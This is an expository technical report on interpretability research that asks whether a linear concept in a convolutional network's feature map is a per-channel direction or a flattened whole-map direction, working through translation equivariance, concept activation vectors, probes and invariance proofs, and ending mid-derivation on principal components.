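# Channel directions and whole-map directions: what counts as a linear concept in a convolutional network

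## Feature maps, channel vectors and what a linear concept is

A convolutional neural network is a neural network for data on a grid, such as photographs or board-game positions. Each of its layers turns one grid of numbers into another. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have often found that a human concept like "dog" or "striped" corresponds to a direction among those numbers. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number. When each number is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up, the total is high if the concept is present and low if it is absent. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks in general represent concepts this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 5 papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December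 2025.

Most of the evidence in that survey comes from language models, where the hypothesis usually concerns one vector at one point in a text. The output of a convolutional layer also has a height and a width, so "a direction" can mean two different things. It can be a short list of weights, one per channel, that can be applied at any position in the image, or a much longer list with a separate weight for every channel at every position. It isn't obvious which should be called a "linear representation", and much of the literature uses one without comment.

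### How a convolutional layer produces its output

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three channels, which hold the red, green and blue values at each pixel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a convolutional layer processes such an input. A small block of weights, called a kernel, slides across the grid. At each location, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and sums the products to get one output number. These numbers form a new grid, which is one channel of the output. Each kernel produces its own channel, so C kernels produce an H × W × C activation tensor, or feature map, where H and W are the height and width of the output grid. (Some authors, including Dumoulin and Visin, use "feature map" for the grid of a single channel.) A simple non-linear step usually follows, such as replacing negative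 values with zero.

The kernel's weights stay the same as it moves, so a 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image has 27 weights whether the image is ten pixels wide or a thousand. A fully connected layer, the older design, flattens the whole input into one long vector and gives every entry its own weight, so it needs more weights for a larger image.

Still, one can always write a convolution as a matrix, like a fully connected layer. Dumoulin and Visin do this for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 grid with one channel. Flattened, the input has 16 numbers and the output has 4, so the convolution becomes a 4 × 16 matrix. Of its 64 entries, 28 are zero, and the other 36 are the same nine kernel weights repeated in each row at shifted positions. Flattening the grid therefore loses nothing. The repeated weights make the operation a convolution, and because every position shares them, shifting the input shifts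 the output with it, a property called translation equivariance.

*Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) writes the same operation with a separate vector for each position. If x_α is the vector of all channel values at position α, the output vector at α is the sum over β of W_β x_(α+β), where β runs over the kernel's offsets (nine for a 3 × 3 kernel) and each W_β is a matrix that does not depend on α. In this notation, the weights act on the channel vector, the C values at one position.

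### The same eight numbers as one vector or as four

For example, a feature map might have two rows, two columns and two channels, with the first channel responding to vertical edges and the second to red. Suppose its values are (3, 0) at the top left, (0, 1) at the top right, (2, 5) at the bottom left and (0, 0) at the bottom right. We can flatten the map row by row into the single vector (3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 0, 0), or keep it as four channel vectors with two entries each.

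The weights (1, 2) define a channel direction, which has one weight per channel and can be applied at any position. Its scores at the four positions are 3, 2, 12 and 0, which together form a map of where the edge-and-red combination occurs.

Several directions in the flattened space use the same two weights. A located direction holds the channel direction at one position and zeros elsewhere. For the bottom left it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0), and its score is 12. A uniform direction repeats the channel direction at every position, (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2), and its score is the sum of the four local scores, 17. Averaging each channel over the map and applying (1, 2) to the averages gives a quarter of that score, so a uniform direction is equivalent to a linear readout of averaged channels, up to a constant. Taking the largest of the four local scores is perhaps a more natural way to test whether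 the concept is present anywhere, but the maximum is not a linear function of the map.

A whole-map direction can have any eight weights. With weights (1, 2) in the left column and (−1, −2) in the right, the score is 3 + 12 − 2 − 0 = 13, which measures how much more of the combination lies on the left. Swapping the map's two columns changes this score to −13, while the uniform direction still gives 17.

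A neighbourhood readout falls between a channel direction and a whole-map direction. It has separate weights for each position in a K × K patch. Applying it at every position is a convolution, with those weights as the kernel.

The difference in size is large in real networks. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, ends its convolutional part with a 7 × 7 × 2048 map, according to the architecture table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025). The counts for a map of that size are:

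| Unit | Weights to choose |
|---|---|
| Channel direction | 2,048 |
| Located direction | 2,048, and one of 49 positions |
| Uniform direction | 2,048 |
| Neighbourhood readout, 3 × 3 | 18,432 |
| Whole-map direction | 100,352 |

A whole-map direction consists of 49 channel directions, one for each position. It is uniform if all 49 are equal, and located if all but one are zero. The dispute over the right unit is therefore largely about how much the 49 should be allowed to differ.

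After its last convolution, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the 49 positions and computes its 1,000 class scores from the 2,048 averages. Each class score is therefore, up to a constant, the readout of a uniform direction, and the network doesn't use the remaining dimensions of the flattened space at that layer. We can't infer anything from this about earlier layers, because their outputs go into further convolutions with the positions intact.

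### Three claims under one name

"The network represents dogs linearly" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that a linear readout detects dogs, that the activations are sums of concept directions with one direction for dogs, or that adding a dog direction to the activations makes the network behave as though the image contained a dog.

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, is enough to support the claim about detection. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation and distinguish it from representation use, which is whether the rest of the network uses the information. A probe doesn't test for use, so it can succeed on information that the network ignores.

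*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer as representing its features by a weighted sum of associated vectors. One attraction of this view is that a layer might represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes it as d neurons storing far more than d features. The features then interfere with one another, because their directions can't all be at right angles. In a feature map, d depends on whether the unit is the channel vector at one position or the whole map. For ResNet-50's last map, d is 2,048 for the channel vector and 100,352 for the whole map.

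Evidence for the third claim comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and observing how the output changes. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. It worked on average but was unreliable for many of the behaviours. It was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Detection and steering therefore seem to be related, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

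Reading and writing a concept can also require different vectors. Suppose a wheel at some position adds 1 to both channels there, and bright light adds 1 to the second channel only. The writing direction, along which a wheel moves the activations, is (1, 1). This vector is a poor wheel detector because light raises its score too. The weights (1, 0) work better because they give 1 for a wheel and 0 for any amount of light. They are the reading direction, which is 45 degrees from the writing direction.

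Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that writing and reading directions are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as arrays of the same length. For example, multiplying the second channel by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But the wheel's writing direction becomes (1, 10), while the second entry of any reading direction must be divided by ten to keep the score the same. In general, when an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, a writing direction v becomes Av and a reading direction w becomes A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A. Converting one kind of direction into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, which the three claims don't supply.

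### What the existing definitions leave open

Two attempts to define a linear representation precisely have been influential. One is a 2024 note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He and his colleagues had earlier called a representation linear if each feature (their word for a concept inside a network) has a direction W_i, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength x_i of its feature. Olah wrote that this definition conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

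He thought the second claim mattered much more, and described it with two properties. "Composition as Addition" means that features present together are represented by the sum of their separate vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger instance of a feature is represented by a longer vector in the same direction. He considered also requiring that a linear function can recover each feature's intensity, up to some noise, but wasn't sure this belonged in the definition.

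*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the note by showing that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can represent a circle, but under Olah's revised definition such a feature can still be linear as long as each point on the circle can grow or shrink along its own ray from the origin.

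The other attempt, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, is more formal. They consider a language model that turns its context x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). They define a concept as something one can vary on its own, such as male to female, which changes "king" to "queen". If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point the same way, that direction represents the concept among the word vectors. They proved that it is also a reading direction, meaning that when the next word is known to be one of such a pair, the log-odds between the two words are linear in the component of λ(x) along that direction.

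Differences between contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", give a second direction, which is used for writing. Adding it to λ(x) raises the probability of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. A concept's writing direction is at right angles to the reading direction of every other concept that can vary independently of it. (The same is true in the wheel example, where the reading direction for light that ignores wheels is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the wheel's writing direction, (1, 1), is zero.) Park and colleagues constructed a "causal inner product" that converts reading directions into writing directions, and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

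Neither account specifies what the unit should be in a tensor with spatial positions. Park and colleagues use one vector λ(x) per context, with no spatial grid, and Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only a model's last layer. The closest counterpart in ResNet-50 is the vector of 2,048 channel averages, which the network combines with 1,000 class vectors in a formula of the same form. The theory therefore fits best after the network has averaged over the positions, when the choice of unit no longer arises.

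Olah's two properties, addition and scaling, can hold in either channel space or whole-map space. If an image has a dog in each of two corners, we can describe its flattened map as the sum of two located dog directions, which makes "dog here" and "dog there" separate features. We can also describe it as a single dog feature, read by a uniform direction, at twice its usual intensity, or as a single dog feature with 49 dimensions, one per position. Addition and scaling work in all three descriptions, but the descriptions differ in what counts as the same concept.

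The newer proposals also leave open whether a linear concept is a channel direction or a whole-map direction. Lee and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to name the model, location, feature and dataset for every claim, but their definition accepts any vector from the location as input, whether one channel vector or the whole flattened map. Yao and colleagues ask that a claim still hold after any rewriting of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. In a convolutional layer, the next layer uses the same kernel everywhere, so rewritings like the tenfold stretch above change a channel in the same way at every position, and both channel directions and whole-map directions can pass the test.

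### Where the two habits began

The habit of flattening goes back to a footnote in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To find a CAV for "striped", Kim and colleagues ran striped images and random images through an image classifier, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart in some layer. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. Their notation was for a layer of m neurons in general, and the footnote adds that a convolutional layer "must be flattened", so that width w, height h and c channels become a vector of m = w × h × c activations. This step only makes the layer fit the notation and isn't an argument that a concept like stripes needs its own weights at every position in the image.

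For ResNet-50's last map, the convention would give a CAV of 100,352 weights, and some of Kim and colleagues' concepts had only 30 example images. With so few examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of images, even with only 2,048 weights. Kim and colleagues noted that even a random collection of images yields a CAV, so they trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

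They then computed how much the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a small step along the "striped" CAV, and reported the fraction of zebra images for which the change was positive. So a vector trained as a reading direction also served as a writing direction. In the wheel example, this would mean moving the activations along (1, 0), a change that no wheel produces.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gave a clear early example of the other habit, reading channels position by position, in *Network Dissection*. They treated each channel as a detector that should have high values where a concept appears. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceeded, counting all positions in all images. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and compared it with regions that people had labelled. A channel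 counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap divided by the combined area of the two regions exceeded 0.04. The labels came from Broden, a collection with 1,197 concepts. When Bau and colleagues assembled it, they dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", so position was not among the concepts they tested.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is a surprisingly low threshold, and that overlap doesn't show whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles the concept. Both points seem right, and the second is again the difference between a channel detecting a concept and the network using it.

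A single channel is a channel direction with a weight of 1 on that channel and 0 on all others. Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels match concepts better than random mixtures do by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer, which mixes them without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So individual channels line up with concepts far more often than random mixtures do, though random mixtures are a weak baseline.

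In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) represented each concept as a weighted combination of channels, learning one weight per channel for each of two tasks. The first task was to mark the concept's region in an image, so they applied the same weights at every position, after using a threshold to convert the channel values to ones and zeros. The second was to detect whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, and for this they applied the weights to each channel's average over all positions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts at marking regions and for 88.1% at classifying images. Most failures involved concepts with few examples or very small objects.

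The two tasks gave different vectors, although the vectors had the same length and came from the same layer. Fong and Vedaldi found that, with the region-marking weights, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean the same direction), followed by "horse". With the image-classifying weights, the closest concepts were "muzzle" and "paw". A likely reason is that an average over the whole image picks up whatever tends to occur with a dog. So anyone who defines a concept by one weight per channel still has to say whether the weights apply at a position or to the whole map.

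Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues later named the competing conventions in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023). A 3D-CAV has C × H × W weights, as in Kim and colleagues' footnote. A 1D-CAV has C weights, as in Net2Vec, and because Mikriukov and colleagues compute it from channel averages, it is in effect a uniform direction. They add a 2D-CAV, with one weight per position and none for individual channels. They trained all three on the same networks and concepts, and the results depended on which type they used.

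## What translation equivariance implies for a concept direction

A whole-map direction for ResNet-50's last feature map consists of 49 channel directions, one for each position. Its definition doesn't relate these directions to one another, but translation equivariance does. If shifting the image shifts the feature map, a readout that works at one position also works at any other. How much this implies about a concept direction depends on whether the concept specifies a location, as in "a box is here", or doesn't, as in "a box is somewhere in the image".

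The arguments are simplest on a grid that wraps around at its edges, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. This makes every shift reversible. Real images have edges and real networks are only roughly equivariant, so in practice the conclusions are approximate.

### Moving the map and moving the weights

Let a feature map x have N = H × W positions, with the channel vector x_p at position p. Write T_s x for the map shifted by s, so that the channel vector now at p is the one that was at p − s:

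(T_s x)_p = x_(p−s)

A whole-map direction w has a channel direction w_p at each position, and its score for the map is

⟨w, x⟩ = Σ_p w_p · x_p

If we shift the map by s and leave the weights where they are, the score becomes Σ_p w_p · x_(p−s). Substituting q = p − s turns this into Σ_q w_(q+s) · x_q, which is the score of the unshifted map under weights that have moved the other way:

⟨w, T_s x⟩ = ⟨T_(−s) w, x⟩

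Moving the map one step to the right while the weights stay fixed has the same effect on the score as moving the weights one step to the left while the map stays fixed.

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, define equivariance for any group of transformations. For shifts, a map Φ from one layer to another is equivariant if Φ(T_s x) = T_s Φ(x) for every input x and every shift T_s, so shifting before or after applying Φ gives the same result. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't move. They note that adding one step, such as averaging the last layer's activations, makes an equivariant network invariant. ResNet-50 ends with this averaging step.

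The eight numbers from the earlier example can be arranged on a ring of four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The channel vectors are (3, 0), (0, 1), (2, 5) and (0, 0), with edges in the first channel and red in the second. Shifting the vectors by one position gives (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 5).

### A concept with a place needs one kernel

Suppose that the score f_0(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b detects a box at position 0. An image has a box at position s exactly when the same image, shifted back by s, has a box at position 0. Because the network is equivariant, shifting the image back also shifts the feature map back, so we can detect the box at s by applying the old readout to the shifted map:

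f_s(x) = f_0(T_(−s) x) = ⟨T_s w, x⟩ + b

The readout for position s therefore has the same weights as the readout for position 0, moved s steps. Written out, with r as the offset from s, it is

f_s(x) = Σ_r w_r · x_(s+r) + b

This is the formula for a convolution with one output channel. The N readouts for "a box is at position s" form a single convolution with kernel w.

The readout at s makes the same mistakes as the readout at 0, on correspondingly shifted images. If every shifted copy of an image is as likely as the original, then the best achievable accuracy is the same at every position. Separate readouts trained at each of 49 positions may still differ when data is limited, but with enough data, letting them differ would not improve accuracy.

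Conversely, any linear map that commutes with shifts is a convolution. To prove this on a wrapped grid, we can write the output at position 0 as ⟨w, x⟩, since it is a linear function of the input. Because the map commutes with shifts, the output at s equals the output at 0 after the input is shifted back by s. That output is ⟨w, T_(−s) x⟩, which is the same kernel applied at s.

Several papers prove more general versions. Kondor and Trivedi proved that a feed-forward network is equivariant to a compact group (such as the finite group of shifts on a wrapped grid) if and only if every layer is a generalised convolution. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding statement for linear maps between signals on two domains, such as grids or spheres. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (Kundu and Kondor, 2025) extends the result to a wider class of spaces and groups.

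Channel directions raise a complication on a continuous plane. Kundu and Kondor found that the general equivariant linear map there consists of an inner product with a shifted template, as above, and a "singular" term for cases that no ordinary template can express. Their example is the identity map, which copies the value at each point and so needs a template concentrated on a single point. *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) handles such cases for feature fields with several channels by allowing the kernel to be a distribution, a generalised function that can have spikes of zero width.

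A channel direction applied at every position is a kernel of this kind, because its output at each position depends only on the channel vector there. This makes it an edge case in the continuous theory. On a grid it needs no special treatment, but it is still only one of many kernels the theorem allows.

On the ring, the kernel with weights (1, 2) at offset 0 is the channel direction from before, with scores of 3, 2, 12 and 0. A wider kernel might have weights (1, 0) at offset 0 and (0, 2) at offset 1, so that it adds the edge value at each position to twice the red value one step to the right. Its scores are 5, 10, 2 and 0. Both kernels are equivariant, so when the ring shifts by one, the first kernel's scores become 0, 3, 2, 12 and the second's become 0, 5, 10, 2.

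Equivariance therefore requires the same kernel at every position, but that kernel can be more than one position wide. A narrow kernel may well be enough, since a channel vector deep in a network already depends on a large patch of the image, and earlier layers could have gathered the evidence for a box into one place. Experiments on game-playing networks have compared kernels of different widths to test whether earlier layers do this.

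The shared kernel is also why the weights (1, 2) refer to edges and red at every position on the ring. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that one could store a photograph's red, green and blue values in a different order at each pixel, but the layer that processes them would then need different weights at each pixel.

### The separate savings from sharing and from narrowness

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated the benefit of sharing one kernel across positions from the benefit of using a narrow kernel. In their artificial task, an image consists of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed signal vector or its negative, and noise of variance σ² covers the whole image. The network must classify the signal as positive or negative.

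They compared three small networks that each compute k readouts, set small values to zero, and add up the results. In the fully connected network, each readout has weights for the entire image. In the locally connected network, each readout has its own weights, but only for its own patch. The convolutional network uses the same d weights on every patch. In this report's terms, with each patch as a position, the fully connected network has k whole-map directions, the locally connected network has k located directions with unrelated weights, and the convolutional network has one channel direction.

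For training methods like gradient descent, Lahoti and colleagues proved bounds on how many examples each network needs. Up to constants, logarithmic factors and the factor σ², they are:

| Network | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | – |
| Locally connected | kd | k(k + d) |
| Convolutional | – | k + d |

The fully connected network has one factor of k because it has to learn where the patches are, and another because it has to learn the signal again in each patch. Restricting each readout to its patch removes the first factor, and sharing the weights removes the second. With k = 49 and d = 2,048, as in ResNet-50's last map, the three expressions k²d, kd and k + d come to about 4.9 million, 100,000 and 2,100. These figures show that both reductions can be large, but they aren't predictions for real probes.

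Equivariance justifies only the saving in training examples that comes from sharing weights across positions. The saving from narrow readouts depends on the signal fitting inside one patch, as it does by design in Lahoti and colleagues' task. If a network spread its evidence for a box over several positions, learning a channel direction would still take few examples, but the direction would miss part of the signal.

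### A concept without a place needs only a uniform direction

Shifting an image doesn't change its label for the concept "a box is somewhere in the image". Suppose again that the data are closed under shifts, and that we judge a direction by a convex loss, meaning that the loss at the average of two scores is never greater than the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error and the usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines are convex.

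Let L(w) be the average loss of a whole-map direction w, with some fixed threshold. Shifting the weights gives the same scores as shifting every map the other way, and the shifted maps are just as common in the data, so L(T_s w) = L(w). Now average the direction over all N shifts:

w̄ = (1/N) Σ_s T_s w

The score of w̄ for any map is the average of the scores of the N shifted directions. By Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values,

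L(w̄) ≤ (1/N) Σ_s L(T_s w) = L(w)

At any position p, the weights of w̄ are (1/N) Σ_s w_(p−s). As s runs over all shifts, p − s runs over all positions, so this is the average of w's channel directions. It doesn't depend on p, so w̄ is uniform. For every whole-map direction, then, some uniform direction does at least as well, so if a best direction exists, at least one best direction is uniform.

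The located direction on the ring has weights (4, 8) at position 0 and zeros elsewhere. Training only on images with the object in one place might produce a direction like this. Its scores across the map's four shifts are 12, 0, 48 and 8. Averaging the direction over the shifts gives a uniform direction with weights (1, 2) at every position, which always scores 17, the mean of the four scores. If the right answer for all four shifts is y, the mean squared error is (17 − y)² for the uniform direction and (17 − y)² + 339 for the located one, where 339 is the variance of the four scores.

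The same decomposition holds for a whole dataset. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) shows that averaging any function over the shifted copies of each input leaves the function's mean unchanged. It also shows that the function's original variance equals the variance of the averaged function plus the average variance among shifted copies. For a concept that has no location, all of the variance among shifted copies is noise.

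*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves the inequality for any function and any convex loss, not only for linear readouts. It also proves that minimising the loss of a linear readout on data closed under the transformations gives an invariant readout, provided the loss is strictly convex and the inputs span the whole space.

Networks with non-linear layers have no such guarantee. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits in four orientations and found that the predictions varied little when they rotated new digits. When they tested the same network on pictures of clothing, its predictions varied more across rotations as training went on. A probe on an equivariant network is less exposed to this problem because the probe is linear and the convolutions already make the activations shift with the image.

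### When the uniform direction is the only best one

Without further conditions, other directions may be as good as the uniform one. This is true of many concept probes, because they have far more weights than examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers on flattened activations from a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images that contained each concept and 50 that didn't. For all 148 concepts, logistic regression classified every training image correctly.

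When this happens, logistic regression has no best direction. Doubling the weights and the threshold always lowers the loss, because it makes every correct answer more confident. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues noted that the resulting direction then depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes, while Adam gave markedly different solutions.

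An L2 penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the loss, removes the ambiguity. Shifting the weights doesn't change the loss, and because it only rearranges them, it doesn't change the length either. Every shifted copy of a minimiser of the penalised loss is therefore also a minimiser. But there is only one minimiser, because if there were two, the direction halfway between them would have a loss no greater than their average loss and a penalty smaller than their average penalty. All the shifted copies must therefore be the same direction, so the minimiser is uniform. In the example, the squared length is 80 for the located direction and 20 for its uniform average, so the uniform direction has the smaller penalty.

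Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list an alternative to training a classifier, which is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. If each class is closed under shifts, each class mean equals its own shifted copies, so both means and their difference are uniform across positions. For the ring and its three other shifts, the mean is (1.25, 1.5) at every position.

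In practice, a flattened probe still need not be uniform, because a hundred photographs don't include every shifted copy of each image, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. If a probe trained on such images gives the centre more weight, this may reflect how people take photographs more than how the network represents the concept. If the training set did include every shifted copy, whole-map directions would have no advantage in fitting it. Suppose a whole-map direction scores every positive example above the threshold and every negative example below it. Averaging that direction over all shifts produces a uniform direction, which gives each example the average score of its shifted copies. Those scores are all on the correct side of the threshold, so their average is too, and the uniform direction also separates the two classes.

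### The limits of a uniform readout

We can reach uniform directions without any data or loss by asking which linear functions of a feature map are exactly invariant to shifts. If ⟨w, T_s x⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ for every tensor x, then ⟨T_(−s) w, x⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ for every x, and two directions that give the same score to every tensor must be equal. So T_(−s) w = w for every s, which forces the weights at all positions to be the same channel direction v. The function is then

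f(x) = v · Σ_p x_p

which applies a channel direction to the channel sums. The condition "for every tensor" matters here. If the network's activations never reach some part of the space, weights there are irrelevant, and a direction could be non-uniform on paper but invariant on every map that occurs.

A sum over positions is also unchanged if we scramble the positions. The ring scores 17 in all 24 orders of its positions. So a linear readout that is invariant to shifts can't use the arrangement of the channel vectors, even for a concept like "an edge somewhere with red to its right", which can occur anywhere but depends on arrangement. It can detect such a concept only if an earlier layer has computed the relation and put the result into individual channel vectors.

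Summing also hides the width of the kernel. The narrow kernel on the ring gave scores of 3, 2, 12 and 0, and the wide one gave 5, 10, 2 and 0, yet both sets add up to 17. For any given input, the sum of a kernel's scores over all positions depends only on the sum of its weights over the offsets. Successfully reading a concept from pooled channels is therefore no evidence that the concept is present in single channel vectors.

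A uniform direction is the best linear readout for a concept that doesn't depend on position, but it may still perform poorly. In Lahoti and colleagues' task, a uniform readout with the right weights picks up the signal from one patch and the noise from all k. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore √k times what it would be if we knew which patch held the signal, or seven times with 49 patches. Their networks avoid much of this noise by setting small local scores to zero before adding them up. More generally, applying a channel direction at each position and then a non-linear rule, such as taking the maximum, can do better than a uniform direction.

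### How much error the invariance removes

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated how much a predictor improves on new data when it is averaged over a group of transformations. Any function splits into an invariant part and a part that averages to zero over the group, and the two parts are uncorrelated if the data are closed under the group. When the true answer is invariant, the second part can only add error. Under squared error, it adds exactly its average squared size, for any predictor, however it was trained. The 339 on the ring is an example of this added error.

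They then considered least-squares regression, with independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance in d dimensions, and a target that is a linear invariant function plus noise of variance σ². They compared the fitted direction with its average over the group. If the number of examples n is greater than d + 1, averaging reduces the expected error on new data by

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

Here dim A is the dimension of the space of directions that average to zero. For shifts of a feature map, d = HWC and dim A = (HW − 1)C, because averaging keeps only the uniform part of a direction, and the uniform directions form a C-dimensional space.

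For the ring, d is 8 and dim A is 6. With 21 examples, averaging reduces the error by 6/12 of the noise variance σ², or half. Before averaging, the fitted direction's error above the unavoidable noise is 8/12 of σ² in the same model, so averaging removes three quarters of it. For a map with 49 positions, the same calculation shows that averaging removes 48/49 of this error, or about 98%.

Averaging after the fit isn't quite as accurate as fitting a uniform direction from the start. On the ring with 21 examples, averaging leaves an error of 2/12 of σ², while regression on the two channel sums would leave 2/18 of σ².

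With fewer examples than dimensions, the difference between the two procedures can be much larger. Elesedy and Zaidi's formula for n < d − 1, applied to the shortest direction that fits the data, has a second term that remains even without noise:

dim A × [ σ_x² ‖θ‖² n(d − n) / (d(d − 1)(d + 2)) + σ² n / (d(d − n − 1)) ]

In this expression θ is the true direction and σ_x² is the variance of each input. For 100 examples of a 7 × 7 × 2048 map, averaging reduces the error by only about 0.1% of the true score's variance, plus 0.1% of the noise variance. The gain is so small because 100 examples span about a thousandth of the 100,352 dimensions, so the fit misses almost all of the true direction, and averaging can't recover it. Regression on the channel sums estimates only 2,048 weights, and in the same model it would capture about 5% of the true direction.

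These figures are surely too pessimistic for real networks. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' flattened probes classified new images well above chance after training on 100 images. But one part of the result still applies to real networks: if a concept isn't tied to a position in the image, the extra dimensions of a whole-map direction can only add error. If "sky" is nearly always at the top of an image, however, weights that differ between the top and the bottom carry useful information, and averaging would discard it.

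### "Where" is not one more direction

Shifts permute the positions in a feature map. If a box produces the channel vector v at position p, it is represented by the located direction at p, and shifting it by s gives the located direction at p + s. The located directions at the H × W positions are orthogonal, so a single channel direction generates a space of H × W dimensions. The box's position corresponds to which of these directions is active, rather than to a separate direction for "how far to the right".

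No direction u represents "one step to the right". If one did, shifting any map would add u to it, and because shifting the all-zero map leaves it unchanged, u would have to be zero. For a particular box, the difference between its maps before and after a step is a vector that removes v from one position and adds it at the next, so it is different for every starting position.

A linear probe can still read the coordinate of a single object. Suppose a box writes (1, 2) at its position on the ring. The whole-map direction with weights p × (0.2, 0.4) at position p gives a score of 2 for a box at position 2 and 3 for a box at position 3. But two boxes at positions 1 and 2 together also score 3, as does one box of triple strength at position 1. The probe works only when the map contains exactly one box of known strength, so its success wouldn't mean that the network has a separate "position" variable.

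Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, proved a stronger result about any continuous encoding, linear or not. They criticise the usual sense of "disentanglement", in which each factor of variation has its own part of the representation. For shifts, this would mean that some coordinates encode only the image's position and the rest encode everything else about the image.

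Their simplest counterexample is an image of three pixels that wraps round. Most such images have three distinct shifted versions. The encoder should map these to three different points in the "place" coordinates, and use the same three points for every image. An entirely black image is unchanged by shifting, so the encoder can't map it to three points. The general theorem is that no continuous encoder can separate the action of a finite group into its own subspace while preserving all the information in the image.

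An invertible linear encoder cannot turn a one-step shift of the ring into a quarter-turn of two coordinates that leaves the other six unchanged. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. The shift moves all eight numbers to new places, so its matrix has only zeros on the diagonal and its trace is 0. In the encoder's coordinates, the quarter-turn would contribute 0 to the trace and each of the six unchanged coordinates would contribute 1, giving a trace of 6.

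Bouchacourt and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with autoencoders, networks that encode an image and then reconstruct it. When they let a rotation of the image act on only two coordinates of the encoding, a model trained on 2,000 simple shapes often replaced the shape with a different one. When they let the transformation act on the whole encoding as a cyclic shift, even a linear encoder learned rotations, and stacked versions learned horizontal and vertical translations together. Convolutional feature maps have this whole-encoding shift structure by design.

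The theorem restricts image classifiers less than it may seem to. It assumes that the encoding keeps everything, whereas a classifier can discard information, and a network trained on photographs doesn't need to handle a black image correctly. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to disentangle position approximately, but they also show that the encoder must be discontinuous around every image with a symmetry. A network might therefore have a few coordinates that track the position of one prominent object, as long as they don't have to work for every image.

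### Principal components come out as waves

Shifts also affect the directions we find without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. If we apply it to flattened maps from data closed under shifts, the covariance between the channel vectors at positions p and q depends only on the offset p − q, so we can write it as a C × C matrix S_(p−q).

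Now try a direction that has the channel vector u at every position, multiplied by a wave a_p = exp(2πikp/N), where k is the number of cycles around the ring. Multiplying this direction by the covariance matrix gives, at position p,

Σ_q S_(p−q) a_q u = a_p × [ Σ_r S_r exp(−2πikr/N) ] u

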